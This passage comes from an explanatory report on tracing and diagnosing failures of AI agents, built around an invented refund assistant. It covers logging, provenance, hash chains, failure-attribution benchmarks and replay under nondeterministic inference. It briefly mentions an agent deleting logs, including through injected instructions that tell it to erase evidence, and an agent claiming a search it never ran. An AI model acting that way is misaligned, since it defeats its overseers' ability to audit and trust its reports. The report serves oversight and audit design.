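System factors are an agent's training and feedback data, learning methods, system prompt and scaffold, which stay the same from one use to the next. A scaffold that always cuts off long policies would be a system factor. Contextual factors are specific to one use, and include an unclear task, an unavailable tool or bad information. The superseded policy is a contextual factor. Cognitive errors are flaws in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts. For example, the model might overlook the 30-day sentence or read it as applying only to unopened goods. Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive" for flaws visible in outputs and behaviour, without assuming that an agent has a humanlike mind.

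An incident can have all three kinds of cause, and distinguishing them is useful mainly because different people can act on each kind. For example, the shop can remove an old policy from its index today, but it can't retrain its provider's model.

| Records | Contents | Causes they help to test |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Inputs and outputs of the model and of each scaffold component, with times and identifiers | System prompts and scaffold logs test system factors. User prompts and outside information test contextual factors. Reasoning text, replies and actions bear on all three. |
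| System documentation and access | Design documents, change logs, code, settings, access to the model | Documents, change logs and code test system factors. Settings and access help with all three, mainly by allowing a rerun. |
| Tool information | Version, permissions, stored data, state, errors | Contextual factors |

Ezell and colleagues' mapping seems too narrow where it links user prompts and outside information only to contextual factors. Records of these inputs are also necessary for diagnosing cognitive errors, since an investigator can't tell that a model overlooked a sentence without knowing that the sentence was in its input. But they aren't sufficient, because they don't show what happened inside the model call.

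*Visibility into AI Agents*, which Ezell and Chan had both worked on a year earlier, was less demanding. It defines activity logs as records of "certain inputs and outputs" and allows logs that hold only summaries, samples, or actions above some level of significance. But it does suggest separate logs for tool use, internal reasoning and memory, and it proposes combining the logs of several agents, because one agent can start others and a malfunction may spread between them.

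The difference comes largely from the purpose. Chan and colleagues wanted to know who uses agents, and where, why and how, which they explicitly distinguish from understanding why a system generated a particular output. A log of significant actions may be enough to trace a financial scam to the person running the agent. But it would probably have missed the cause of the refusal, because nobody would class retrieving a routine policy passage as a significant action. Logging only significant actions requires somebody to know in advance which steps will matter. The later proposal avoids this problem by recording the model and the other components completely by default.

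The two 2026 papers on log analysis are about finding patterns in large collections of runs, mostly from tests. Dubois and colleagues count any record generated by using an AI system as a log. They add that a reader needs to understand the task, the model's settings, the scaffold, the environment and the agent's instructions. Kirgis and colleagues divide the material into inputs, execution and outputs, and observe that answering different questions requires different parts. The steps of the run may be enough to find out whether an agent did something skilful, but deciding whether it cheated also requires every instruction and constraint it received.

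These methods need changes before they can be used to investigate incidents. Dubois and colleagues suggest removing incomplete runs as one step in preparing a collection, which makes sense for comparing models. An investigator should keep them, because a run that crashed just after sending a payment may be the whole incident.

### Spans, parents and provenance

Each row of the refund trace corresponds to a *span*, the record of one operation with its start, end and a set of fields. Every span carries a number shared by all spans from the same request, and the number of its parent, the operation that started it. In the refund trace, the assistant's handling of the message is the parent of all five steps. If policy retrieval called an outside search service, that call would be a child of step 2.

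OpenTelemetry's conventions standardise field names so that tools from different companies can read one another's spans. They define separate spans for model calls, retrieval and tool execution. Greptime (2026), a database company, points out that older tracing had spans for web requests and database queries but none for invoking an agent, which the newer conventions add.

By default, though, software that follows these conventions should leave out the instructions, the messages and the model's replies, because they are often large and sensitive. The text of a search, the retrieved documents, the tool arguments and the tool results are also optional. With the default settings, the shop's trace would record that a model call took place, which model answered and how many tokens it used. The "Received" and "Returned" columns would be almost empty, and the 14-day passage would be missing. Someone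 who intends to investigate failures has to switch these fields on beforehand.

Even then, the minimum contents for a retrieved document are a number and a relevance score. When volume or sensitivity is a concern in production, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content elsewhere, under separate access controls, and putting a reference in the span, as the refund trace does with files 3a and 3b. OpenTelemetry's document still lists a common format for those references as future work. Many monitoring systems also save money by keeping only a sample of spans. A sample is enough for measuring speed, but a system that keeps 1 percent of its traces has a 99 percent chance of losing the trace of any particular refusal.

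The standard is also still changing. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, a post on the blog of software vendor TrueFoundry, reports that the project moved the conventions to their own repository in June 2026. They were still marked as in development there and had no official release by 21 August. Field names may therefore differ between traces from different years, so a trace should include the version of the conventions it follows.

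Parent links record which operation started which, but not where the data went. In the refund trace, steps 2 and 3 have the same parent, and the "Parent" column doesn't show that the passage from step 2 ended up in the prompt at step 3.

A second standard, *PROV-DM*, is better at this. *PROV-DM*, from the web standards body W3C, describes where data came from in terms of entities, activities and agents. Entities are things such as the policy document, the prompt and the refusal. Activities are events, such as the retrieval and the model call, that use or generate entities. An agent bears responsibility for an entity or an activity, and may be a person or a company as well as a program.

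An investigator could follow the derivations backwards from the refusal. The model call generated the refusal from the prompt, which the scaffold had derived from the order record and version 3 of the policy. Retrieval took version 3 from the index of 20 June. The agent responsible for that index is the shop's support team, which should have removed the old document. Parent links wouldn't have led the investigator to the team, because the index wasn't built as part of the customer's request.

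A trace can use both systems if each span has an extra field listing the entities it used. W3C also provides for the provenance of provenance, which here is a record of who wrote the trace.

### Who should write the record

Software outside the model should write the trace. If the shop asked the model to log its own steps, every entry would be the model's own account, like the reason field. The model might summarise a tool's result wrongly or log a lookup that never happened.

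The scaffold is in a better position because it handles the actual text, but its log can also be wrong. For example, it might log a prompt that another function then shortens before the model receives it. It is safer to use a *gateway*, a separate program that all model and tool calls must pass through and that copies all traffic in both directions. The gateway should number its entries so that gaps are visible. The shop also has to decide what happens when the gateway can't write to the trace. The assistant could perhaps keep answering questions about opening hours, but it probably shouldn't keep sending money.

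The agent should be unable to alter or delete entries. An agent that can run commands on a server might delete log files just to free up disk space, and an attacker who gets instructions into its prompt, as with EchoLeak, could tell it to remove the evidence. The gateway should therefore run under an account that the agent can't use, preferably on another machine. The same restriction makes sense for the staff who built the assistant, since they might want to change the record of what went wrong.

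One safeguard is append-only storage, which accepts new entries but rejects changes and deletions. An administrator may still be able to turn this protection off, but a hash chain makes tampering with the entries detectable.

### How a hash chain reveals edits

A hash function turns any text into a short value of fixed length. With a good one, such as SHA-256, any change to the text gives a completely different value, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second text with the same value. In a hash chain, the value for each entry also depends on the value before it:

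h_i = H(h_{i-1}, record_i)

Here record_i is entry number i, h_{i-1} is the value for the previous entry, and H is the hash function. The latest value therefore depends on every entry so far.

As a toy example, let H multiply the previous value by 7, add the record and keep the last three digits, starting from 0. Suppose the five steps of the refund trace are represented by 412, 14, 530, 205 and 671, where 14 stands for the 14-day policy. Someone later changes the 14 to 30 to hide the superseded policy.

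| Step | Original record | Original value | Edited record | Recalculated value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 412 | 412 | 412 | 412 |
| 2 | 14 | 898 | 30 | 914 |
| 3 | 530 | 816 | 530 | 928 |
| 4 | 205 | 917 | 205 | 701 |
| 5 | 671 | 090 | 671 | 578 |

If the editor changes only the record, the stored value at step 2 is still 898, but anyone who recalculates it gets 914, so the edit and its location are obvious. A more careful editor will also recalculate all the later values. The file is then internally consistent, but it ends in 578 instead of 090.

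Only someone who kept the 090 elsewhere can detect this, so the shop should regularly send the latest value to somebody its own staff can't overrule, such as an outside auditor. The auditor needs only the value, not the trace. The final value alone doesn't show which entry changed, but if the auditor also holds the earlier value of 412, she can tell that the chain is intact up to step 1 and that the changed entry comes after that.

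The toy function would be useless in practice because the editor could also change the last record from 671 to 183, and the chain would again end in 090. SHA-256 prevents this because no known method comes close to finding a compensating change.

If the shop deposits a value every hour, someone has up to an hour to rewrite the newest entries unnoticed. Removing entries from the end leaves a shorter chain that is still valid, and the auditor can detect the removal only if she holds a value from after those entries. The chain shows that a record changed but doesn't restore the original, so the shop also needs a second copy of the trace.

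A hash chain protects an entry once it is written, but doesn't ensure that the entry is true. If the order database had the wrong purchase date, the gateway would copy that date and the chain would preserve the mistake. The chain would also preserve a deliberate falsehood, and it can't reveal an event that nobody recorded. To find a false entry, an investigator has to compare it with a record the shop didn't write, such as the payment company's log or the customer's receipt.

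## How often can the cause of a failure be found by reading the trace?

Even with a complete and accurate trace, someone has to find the step that went wrong. The refund trace has only five steps, so anyone who knows that the current policy allows 30 days can find it easily. An agent that browses the web or edits code may take a hundred steps, and several may contain mistakes that had no effect on the outcome.

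*Failure attribution* means identifying the component and the step responsible for a failure. Researchers have studied it mostly in multi-agent systems, where agents with different roles share a task. For example, an orchestrator might plan the work while other agents search the web or run code. Finding the exact step that caused the failure (step-level attribution) is harder than finding the agent at fault (agent-level attribution), because one agent may act twenty times in a run.

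### Which step counts as the cause

In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) call an error decisive if replacing it with a correct action would have turned the failure into a success. When several errors qualify, they choose the earliest. In the refund trace, that is the policy retrieval at step 2, because the assistant would presumably have approved the refund if it had received version 4.

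Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, instead look for the step at which failure became inevitable, given each component's duties. They treat an error as recoverable while a later component has the job of catching it. If that component misses the error, the missed check is the decisive step. In their example, an agent makes up a fact and a verifier two steps later does not notice, so they attribute the failure to the verifier.

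These rules can give different answers for the same run. If the shop's rule check at step 4 was supposed to confirm that the policy was still in force, Chen and colleagues would blame step 4, but Zhang and colleagues would still blame step 2. The shop should probably repair both. In a test of attribution, though, the "correct" answer depends partly on how one decides which step was supposed to check which. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) allows several defensible answers for one failure.

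Chen and colleagues define failure as inevitable when every feasible continuation fails, but applying this definition still requires judgement. Taken literally, it would rarely be met before the end of a run, because models generate tokens partly at random and could recover by luck. In practice, people have to decide what a component ought to have caught.

### The first scores and later ones

The Who&When dataset from Zhang and colleagues contains 184 logs of failed runs on questions that agents had to research. According to *StepFinder* (2026), 126 of the logs come from teams of agents that a program assembled, one team for each question. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a system of five agents designed by hand. The program-assembled teams took at most 10 steps, while Magentic-One took up to 130.

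Three experts labelled each log with the agent at fault, the decisive step and a reason. They spent a total of 84 hours on this, were unsure about 15 to 30 percent of their labels, and settled those by discussion. Some cases were slow because the log didn't contain enough information. For example, to decide whether an agent had overlooked a fact on a website, an expert had to check the website for it.

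The researchers then had the language model GPT-4o look for the mistake in each log in three ways. In the first, it read the whole log at once. In the second, it read one step at a time and stopped at the first step it marked as a mistake. In the third, binary search, it picked which half of the log contained the mistake, then repeated this on the chosen half until one step remained. The table gives its accuracy in percent when it also had the correct answer to the original question.

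| Reading method | Right agent, generated teams | Right agent, Magentic-One | Right step, generated teams | Right step, Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1 | 12.0 | 19.1 | 4.2 |
| All at once | 54.3 | 55.2 | 12.5 | 5.3 |
| Step by step | 35.2 | 34.5 | 25.5 | 7.0 |
| Binary search | 44.1 | 51.7 | 24.0 | 6.9 |

Reading the whole log at once found the agent responsible for the failure most often, but on the shorter logs it found the step where the failure began less often than random guessing would. Reading step by step found the right step more often but used about five times as many tokens. On the longest logs, with more than 90 steps, all three methods almost never found the right step.

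The results are better if an approximate answer is enough. When the researchers accepted any guess within five steps of the right one, the all-at-once method succeeded on 43 percent of the Magentic-One logs. A person could then read about 11 steps instead of a hundred. Across all the Magentic-One logs, every method correctly identified the agent that made decisive errors most often. This helps a developer decide which agent to improve first, but it doesn't help someone investigating one disputed output.

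Newer models do much better. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five recent commercial models on Who&When. On the generated teams' logs, step accuracy ranged from 43 percent for Claude Sonnet 5 to 52 percent for GPT-5.6 Terra. On the Magentic-One logs, it ranged from 25 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 39 percent for Claude Opus 4.8, and the best agent accuracy was 82 percent, for Claude Opus 5.

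The percentages are consistent with test sets of about 63 and 28 logs, so a single answer changes the Magentic-One scores by 3.6 points and the ranking of the models means little, but the improvement over GPT-4o's 7 percent is probably real. Other researchers have published specialised methods. Chen and colleagues tried to reproduce four that had no runnable code available and couldn't match the published performance.

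Scores are highest on failures that researchers created on purpose. The Who&When Pro dataset contains about 12,000 failed runs, according to *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026). Researchers inserted an error at one step, so they knew which step caused the failure without paying experts to read the log. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves out the dataset's single-agent runs because attribution on them is "nearly saturated".

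But planted errors can leave clues that real ones don't. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) examined the runs of one of the dataset's agents, which plays text games. No reasoning followed the inserted error, so a program that picked the last step with any reasoning was right 99.7 percent of the time. Models trained on the dataset's labels beat GPT-4.1, an older model, by 41 points on these runs. Adding some task-related reasoning after the error lowered the trained models' scores by up to 99 points, but lowered the scores of models without that training by at most 9. Near-perfect scores on planted errors are therefore weak evidence that a model could explain a real failure.

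### How much the missing records matter

Who&When's logs mainly contain what the agents wrote. For the generated teams, the dataset also includes the agents' system prompts and tools, but not the full input each agent received at each step. To find out how much this matters, Chen and colleagues built a dataset called TraceElephant with fuller records.

They ran three systems on research questions and programming tasks. Captain-Agent assembles a team for each task, as in Who&When's generated runs, while Magentic-One uses a fixed team. SWE-Agent is a single agent that edits code. Its planning, orchestration and tool use count as separate components. Of 380 runs, 220 failed: 85 by Captain-Agent, 91 by Magentic-One and 44 by SWE-Agent.

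A program between each system and its model copied every request and reply, much like the gateway proposed for the shop. For every step, the dataset has the agent's complete input, its output and the raw logs of any tools it used. Each trace also has metadata: the task, the agents' prompts and tools, and the system's design and code.

Three people with experience of building such systems first labelled the failures independently. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They then discussed the doubtful cases until they agreed on all of them. So even people with the full trace disagreed fairly often at first about which step was decisive.

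The main automated reader was GPT-4o, working as an agent. It could list the outputs of all steps, open the input and output of any one step, and submit an answer. The researchers also told it the correct answer to the task or, for programming, which tests had failed. They removed parts of the record to see how GPT-4o's accuracy changed.

| Records available to the reader | Right agent | Right step |
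|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 66% | 30% |
| Without metadata | 57% | 23% |
| Without inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Without either | 54% | 17% |

The paper's abstract reports a gain of up to 76 percent from full traces. This is a relative increase, from 17 to 30 percent, so the full trace let the reader find the right step in 13 more failures out of every hundred. The gain for agents was 12 percentage points, or 22 percent in relative terms.

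Removing the inputs lowered step accuracy by 11 points, removing the metadata lowered it by 7, and removing both lowered it by only 13. The two kinds of record probably overlap, since the agents' instructions can appear in both. If a developer could keep only one of them, the inputs would be the better choice based on these numbers.

Chen and colleagues value a record of inputs because, as with the refund prompt, it helps distinguish a component that reasoned badly from one that received incomplete or altered information.

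They also reviewed the 184 cases in Who&When and estimated that in at least 21 percent of them (about 39), developers can't reliably attribute the failure from the outputs alone. In one example, they reran the original system to restore the missing inputs, which largely resolved the ambiguity. The 21 percent estimate is their own judgement, and they had a reason to find gaps in the older dataset, but it is consistent with the experiment on removing records.

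The experiment used GPT-4o as the reader, an old model that newer ones easily beat on Who&When. A better reader might get more out of the full trace, or it might guess the missing context so well that the records make less difference. Investigators may also lack the correct answer to the task, which the reader had, because the two sides in a real dispute may disagree about what it is. Without that answer, step accuracy fell from 30 to 26 percent and agent accuracy from 66 to 59 percent.

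### Adding a system that can be rerun

Chen and colleagues also kept each system in a form they could run again. In this version of the test, GPT-4o first named up to three suspect steps. For each one, it identified a possible mistake and predicted what the step would have produced without it. Software then replayed the run up to the suspect step, changed that step's input to steer the agent away from the mistake, and let the system continue. If the next three steps matched the prediction and the earlier problem didn't return, that strengthened the suspicion.

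This raised step accuracy from 30.3 to 33.3 percent and agent accuracy from 65.9 to 66.7 percent. The paper describes the first gain as 10 percent, which is again relative. Three percentage points is a small gain given the effort of keeping a whole system runnable, although this use of replay was simple and stopped long before the end of the task.

They stopped early because many failures came from the design of the system, so correcting one step might not make the run succeed. Longer replays also added more random variation. If no single correction would have turned a failure into a success, then no step was decisive in Zhang and colleagues' sense, and picking one because the dataset requires an answer is arbitrary.

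### Why models misread long traces

The length of traces may be one reason that failures are hard to diagnose. In *TRAIL*, Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) asked models to find every error in 148 traces and give its type and location. Four people with experience of software engineering and debugging had marked 841 errors in these traces, an average of almost six per trace. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11 percent for type and location combined. This task is harder than finding one decisive step, so the score isn't comparable with those on Who&When.

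Some traces filled much of a model's context window or exceeded it. The errors can also be easy to overlook. In one trace, an agent wrote that it would call a search agent, but its code only printed the task description. A reader who trusted the sentence would assume the search had taken place. In another, a model printed a tool's entire output although its instructions set a limit of 500 characters. To notice this, the reader has to remember an instruction from much earlier in the trace.

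Models also have trouble finding errors whose effects appear late. On Magentic-One's runs in TraceElephant, they found 52 percent of the decisive steps that fell in the last third of the run, 19 percent of those in the middle third and 8 percent of those in the first. Chen and colleagues suggest that a bad plan may look harmless until later steps fail, while a late error often leaves a visible contradiction close by.

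Long traces are harder for human readers too. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three people labelled the critical step in each of 486 failed runs. Their agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.91 for runs that averaged 29 steps and 0.67 for coding runs that averaged 120. The coding runs also differed in subject, so length may not explain the whole difference.

Zheng and colleagues tested whether a model might find the faulty step internally but fail to report it. They gave Who&When logs to seven small open models and recorded the activations at the end of each step. They then trained a *linear probe*, which scores a step by multiplying each activation by a learned weight and adding up the results. The step with the highest score is the probe's answer.

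For the largest model, Qwen 7B, the best prompting method found the right step in 14 percent of the generated teams' logs, while the probe found it in 48 percent. Zheng and colleagues call this a "knows-but-won't-say" gap.

The evidence doesn't fully support that name. The researchers trained the probe on labelled failures from the same dataset, while the model had only a written instruction. The probe may have learned something about where errors tend to occur in these logs, much as the trained models in the audit learned where the reasoning stopped. Eftekharizadeh's warning also applies, since information that an analyst can recover from activations may not affect the model's answer.

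A second experiment partly addresses this objection. Attention heads are parts of a network that pass information from one token to another. The researchers identified heads that tended to attend most to the faulty step, took a vote among them, and added the winning step to the signal in the heads that influence the written answer. This raised Qwen 7B's step accuracy on the same logs from 14 to 30 percent, so the signal can improve the answer when someone connects it to the output. The experiment did not isolate the effect of a trace's length, and it is unknown whether the result also applies to the much larger models that people would use for investigations.

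### Turning a trace into a report

Long traces can be shortened before a model reads them. *TraceSIR* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) converts a trace into a table of thoughts, actions and observations, and a model summarises any entry that is too long. Other models then diagnose each failed run and write a report about the whole set. Six specialists, who did not know which system had produced each report, rated these reports an average of 9.7 points higher on a 100-point scale than reports by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

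The specialists judged the quality of the reports, including their structure and usefulness. They did not score the diagnoses against known causes, so the result can't be compared with the accuracy figures above. Language models sometimes gave far higher ratings than the specialists did. On one group of tasks, the specialists gave Claude Code's reports 40 points and the model judges gave them 81. Summarising can also lose evidence, such as the telltale file path in AgentHarm's error messages.

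These reports are for developers, but a customer may want an explanation too. Vineis and colleagues, whose software checks an agent's requirements against its trace, wrote their explanations for people without technical knowledge. For example, the refund assistant might be required to establish the refund period.

For each requirement, a model uses the agent's next action to infer its commitment, meaning whether it treats the matter as settled. In an invented example, an assistant that retrieves a policy and then makes a decision has treated the refund period as settled, but one that searches again has not. The software separately records internal evidence, which comes from the agent's own notes or the text it sends to tools, and external evidence, which tools return. Ordinary code then assigns one of eight labels.

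| Treated as settled? | Internal evidence? | External evidence? | Label | What the refund assistant might do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Fully grounded | Retrieves a limit, notes it and decides |
| Yes | Yes | No | Self grounded | Writes down a limit without looking it up and decides |
| Yes | No | Yes | Externally grounded | Retrieves a limit and decides |
| No | No | No | Genuine gap | Finds no limit and keeps searching |
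| Yes | No | No | Ungrounded | Decides although no limit appears anywhere |
| No | Yes | No | Missed internal evidence | Notes a limit, then searches for it |
| No | No | Yes | Missed external evidence | Retrieves a limit, then searches again |
| No | Yes | Yes | Missed recognition | Retrieves and notes a limit, then searches again |

The last four labels mark a mismatch between what the agent did and what the trace supports. The finished explanation for the customer might read: "The assistant found a policy that allows refunds within 14 days. Your request came after 25 days, so the assistant refused it."

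The full evaluation covered 548 traces from three agents. The researchers tested explanations written directly from the raw trace, as well as structured reports that the model filled in all at once, without the step-by-step checks. For each of the 32 traces in the human part of the study, a person built a reference report from the raw trace.

The checked reports matched an average of 82 percent of the entries in the reference, while the reports completed in one go matched 6 percent. A single wrong label or citation made an entry count as wrong. The checked method did worse on one of the three agents, matching 64 percent. In the ratings of overall quality, 97 percent of the explanations from checked reports were rated favourably, compared with 22 or 31 percent of direct explanations (the paper gives both figures).

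Human raters judged 90 percent of the explanations written from the unchecked reports to be faithful to those reports and only 48 percent to be complete. The writing step mostly worked, but it started from poor reports.

Direct prompting failed to produce any explanation for 99 of the 548 traces, even after 20 attempts, partly because some traces were too long. A model judge approved of 83 percent of the direct explanations overall, while a human rater approved of 22 percent of the same explanations. But when the same judge compared explanations with the checked report, it caught 14 of the 16 that the human had found unfaithful to the trace. A good intermediate report may therefore help someone check an explanation as well as write one.

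An explanation can be faithful to a trace and still mislead its reader. The invented message to the refund customer is faithful, and the label for the refund period would be "externally grounded", which counts as agreement, but the policy was out of date and she should have got her money. Vineis and colleagues say they don't assess whether the agent's final answer is correct. The label "self grounded" also counts as agreement, even though the agent may have made up the fact it wrote down. Because the software infers commitments from actions, it can't show what made the model choose those actions.

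### What the figures mean for the two claims

The experiment on removing records supports the weak claim that some failures can't be explained without a trace. The same reader was less accurate on the same runs when it had fewer records. But GPT-4o, working from outputs alone, still found the right agent in 54 percent of cases and the right step in 17 percent. Newer models found between a quarter and a half of the decisive steps in Who&When's incomplete logs. So the claim applies to a substantial minority of failures, perhaps the fifth that Chen and colleagues estimate.

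A good trace is often not enough for software to find the cause of a failure. Even with the full trace, the correct answer and a system it could rerun, GPT-4o failed to identify the step responsible in two cases out of three, partly because it reads traces poorly. Human experts given the same traces agreed with each other much more often than GPT-4o was right, and after discussion they agreed every time. A trace may therefore contain enough for a trained person to find the cause in several hours, although the experts' agreement doesn't prove they were right.

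Even with better readers, the trace won't always reveal the cause, because sometimes the cause isn't in the agent's behaviour. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) set aside 12 of 100 failed runs for this reason. If the decisive step is a model call, identifying it doesn't explain why the model replied as it did.

Someone who labels a step as decisive is predicting that the run would have succeeded if that step had been different. Reading the trace can make this prediction plausible, but confirming it requires a counterfactual test, like those in the debugging method DoVer.

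## Can a past decision be run again and tested?

To test a suspected cause, someone has to run at least part of the system again. The trace only records what happened in the original run. It can show the shop's staff which policy the retrieval step returned and that the model replied "refuse", but not whether the model would have refused again a minute later.

In a replay, staff send the recorded prompt to the same model with the same settings. If the model asks for a tool, software returns the recorded result instead of calling the tool. Fifty replays show how typical the refusal was. If the model refuses 49 times, something in the prompt or the model reliably produces refusals. If it refuses twice, the original refusal was an unlikely result, and the temperature may matter more than the policy. Replay can also reveal errors in the record. The rule check is ordinary code, so if version 12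 now blocks a decision that the log lists as passed, either the log or the version number is wrong.

Only a counterfactual test, such as a replay with one sentence of the policy removed, gives direct evidence of what affected the decision. It is also the most demanding method, because the model may take steps in the changed run that it didn't take in the original. If the new prompt leads the model to look up a second order, the trace contains no result for that lookup. Staff then have to find one in a dated copy of the database or make one up.

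### Why the same prompt can get a different reply

Some of the variation comes from deliberate random sampling. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) points out that reusing the seed makes a model call repeatable only if the model, its input, the sampling method and the numerical details of the computation also stay the same.

The numerical details are the hardest to hold constant. At a temperature of 0, the software always picks the token with the highest score and needs no random numbers, yet replies from ordinary servers still vary. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traced this mainly to how servers group requests.

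Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. For example, (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 gives 0, because rounding removes the 0.1 from such a large sum, but 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) gives 0.1. A language model adds up long lists of numbers to compute each score.

A server processes several customers' requests together, as a batch, to use its hardware efficiently. The software splits up the additions differently for different batch sizes, so the refund request might get slightly different scores at noon, when the server is busy, and at three in the morning.

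Thinking Machines Lab found that a typical model gives identical scores when the server repeats exactly the same batch. Differences between runs therefore don't come from processor cores finishing their work in an unpredictable order, as people had often assumed. For a customer, they come from changes in how many other people are using the server.

A tiny difference in the scores usually has no effect, but when two tokens are almost tied, it can change which one is chosen, and that token becomes input to everything that follows. Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different replies. All the replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and 8 with "New York City". When the lab used software that adds numbers in the same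 order whatever the batch size, which it calls batch-invariant, all 1,000 replies were the same.

*LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) compared replies to requests processed alone with replies to the same requests processed in changing batches. In most cases, the replies matched for hundreds of tokens before the first difference, and almost no tokens matched directly after it. A disputed decision late in a long reply is therefore more likely to be affected by batching than one in the first line.

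### What repeatable replies cost

Batch-invariant software is slower. In Thinking Machines Lab's test, a job that took 26 seconds on an ordinary server took 55 seconds at first and 42 after an improvement. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34 percent for SGLang, an open-source program for running models on servers. In one of its tests, 50 trials produced 18 different outputs in normal mode, while deterministic mode produced only one output in every test. SGLang also accepts a seed for each request, so replies can be repeated even at temperatures above 0.

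Making one customer's reply repeatable can also slow down replies to others. Gond and colleagues ran 11 requests together and generated 931 tokens per second. When one of the 11 required a repeatable reply, all of them had to use the slower calculation, and the speed fell to about 415. Their alternative generates tokens at normal speed, then recomputes recent ones in fixed-size blocks, but only for requests that need repeatable replies. If the two versions differ, the software goes back to the last matching token and continues from there. *CoRun* (2026) pads batches to a constant size, since most of the fast calculations give a token the same result anywhere in a batch of the same shape.

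An investigator would have to hold more than batch size constant. Replies can also change with the number of processors that share a model, according to *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*. *DiFR* (2025) notes that in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some parts of the network, the choice of parts can depend on the other requests in the batch. *Vosti* (2026) adds that the software that schedules requests and reuses earlier computations can change results. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) proposes an order of addition that doesn't depend on the type of processor, which would help if the original hardware were unavailable.

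vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes the feature as an option in another widely used server program. But Gond and colleagues observe that people mostly use deterministic modes for debugging and verification, and LMSYS recommends its own for debugging and reproducibility. An investigator should therefore assume that a disputed reply came from an ordinary server. Turning on deterministic mode afterwards makes the replays agree with each other, but it may add the numbers in a different order from the original server, so the replays could all agree on a different reply.

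Exact repetition matters if someone claims that the recorded reply is a forgery, or if the harmful output was so rare that ordinary replays never produce it. Varied replays are often more useful for finding out what caused a model to refuse a refund, because a single repeatable reply doesn't show whether the model nearly approved it.

### What staff can't run again

Providers also retire models. If M-0514 is no longer available, the shop can't replay step 3. A test on its successor shows only how the successor behaves, just as Uber's rerun of the Tempe data tested newer software. The shop could avoid this by using an open model and keeping a copy of its weights, along with software and hardware that can run it.

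Tools can also return different results on a rerun, even with the same seed, because someone may have edited a web page or an order record. Hydari and Iqbal suggest using dated copies, recorded results or stand-ins for live tools. They would also freeze the assembled prompt, memory and list of tools. The list matters because a newly added tool changes the model's input even if the model never calls it.

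Some actions can't safely be repeated. If a replay reaches the payment service, the customer may get a second refund. A stand-in for the service can return the old receipt without moving any money, but if the changed run requests a £20 refund instead of £40, the old receipt doesn't show whether the payment company would have accepted the new request. Human approvals are even harder to repeat, because a staff member who approved the refusal in June and has since read the complaint can't decide again as if she hadn't.

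### How much did one party contribute?

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, give a formula for what a counterfactual test tries to measure. They define the causal contribution of a party as

κ(p, ω, τ) = Pr[ω | τ] − Pr[ω | τ_{-p}]

Here p is a party, such as the team that writes the shop's policy, and ω is the harm, in this case a wrongful refusal. The trajectory τ is the sequence of situations and actions in the run. τ_{-p} is the trajectory with p's relevant decisions removed or neutralised, p's role still filled, and other conditions held fixed "where meaningful". The two Pr terms are the probabilities of the harm on the actual and altered trajectories. If these are 0.9 and 0.3, the party's contribution is 0.6.

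Hu and colleagues call κ a "theoretical anchor" because nobody can observe it directly. The altered trajectory never happened, and a raw log records one outcome but not its probability. They use the formula to specify what evidence people should look for when they disagree about a cause, and they list replay as one way to approximate κ.

Taken literally, the first term, the probability of a refusal given the whole run, is 1, because the whole run includes the refusal. To estimate anything by replay, staff have to choose a point in the run, keep everything before it fixed, and run the rest again. This requires both the trace and a system that still runs.

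In their own experiments, Hu and colleagues trained monitors to predict from the first part of an agent's run whether it would fail, but they didn't measure κ. The monitors did much better than chance, which the paper presents as evidence that a "causal signal" is measurable while an agent runs. But a monitor can predict failure from signs that don't cause it. For example, an agent that has clicked the same button six times will probably fail, though the clicking may only be a symptom of a missing page.

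### A worked test of the refund

Suppose in another version of the refund case, retrieval returned the current policy, which allows 30 days. The policy also contains an ambiguous sentence: "Promotional orders may be subject to a shorter period." The customer had used a code for free delivery, which the shop doesn't regard as a promotion, and the model refused her refund.

In an invented example, staff replay the model call 50 times with the recorded prompt, and the model refuses 42 times. They then remove the ambiguous sentence and replay the call another 50 times, and the model refuses 6 times. The refusal rate falls from 0.84 to 0.12, so the sentence's estimated contribution is 0.72.

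With only 50 runs each, some of that difference could be luck. The usual approximation for the standard error of a difference between two rates is

√(0.84 × 0.16 / 50 + 0.12 × 0.88 / 50) ≈ 0.069

A 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 0.14, on either side of the estimate, so it runs from 0.58 to 0.86. The sentence clearly makes refusals much more likely with this prompt, this model and these settings. The interval covers only random variation between runs. It doesn't account for whether the provider has changed the model since June, or whether a different customer's order would give a different result.

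The test can't prove that the sentence caused the original refusal, because the model sometimes refuses without it. If 100 customers had exactly this prompt, each with her own random draws, about 84 would be refused with the sentence and about 12 without it. At most 12 of the 84 would have been refused anyway, so the sentence made the difference for at least 72 of them, or 86 percent. The actual customer is one of the 84, but the replays don't show whether the sentence made the difference for her.

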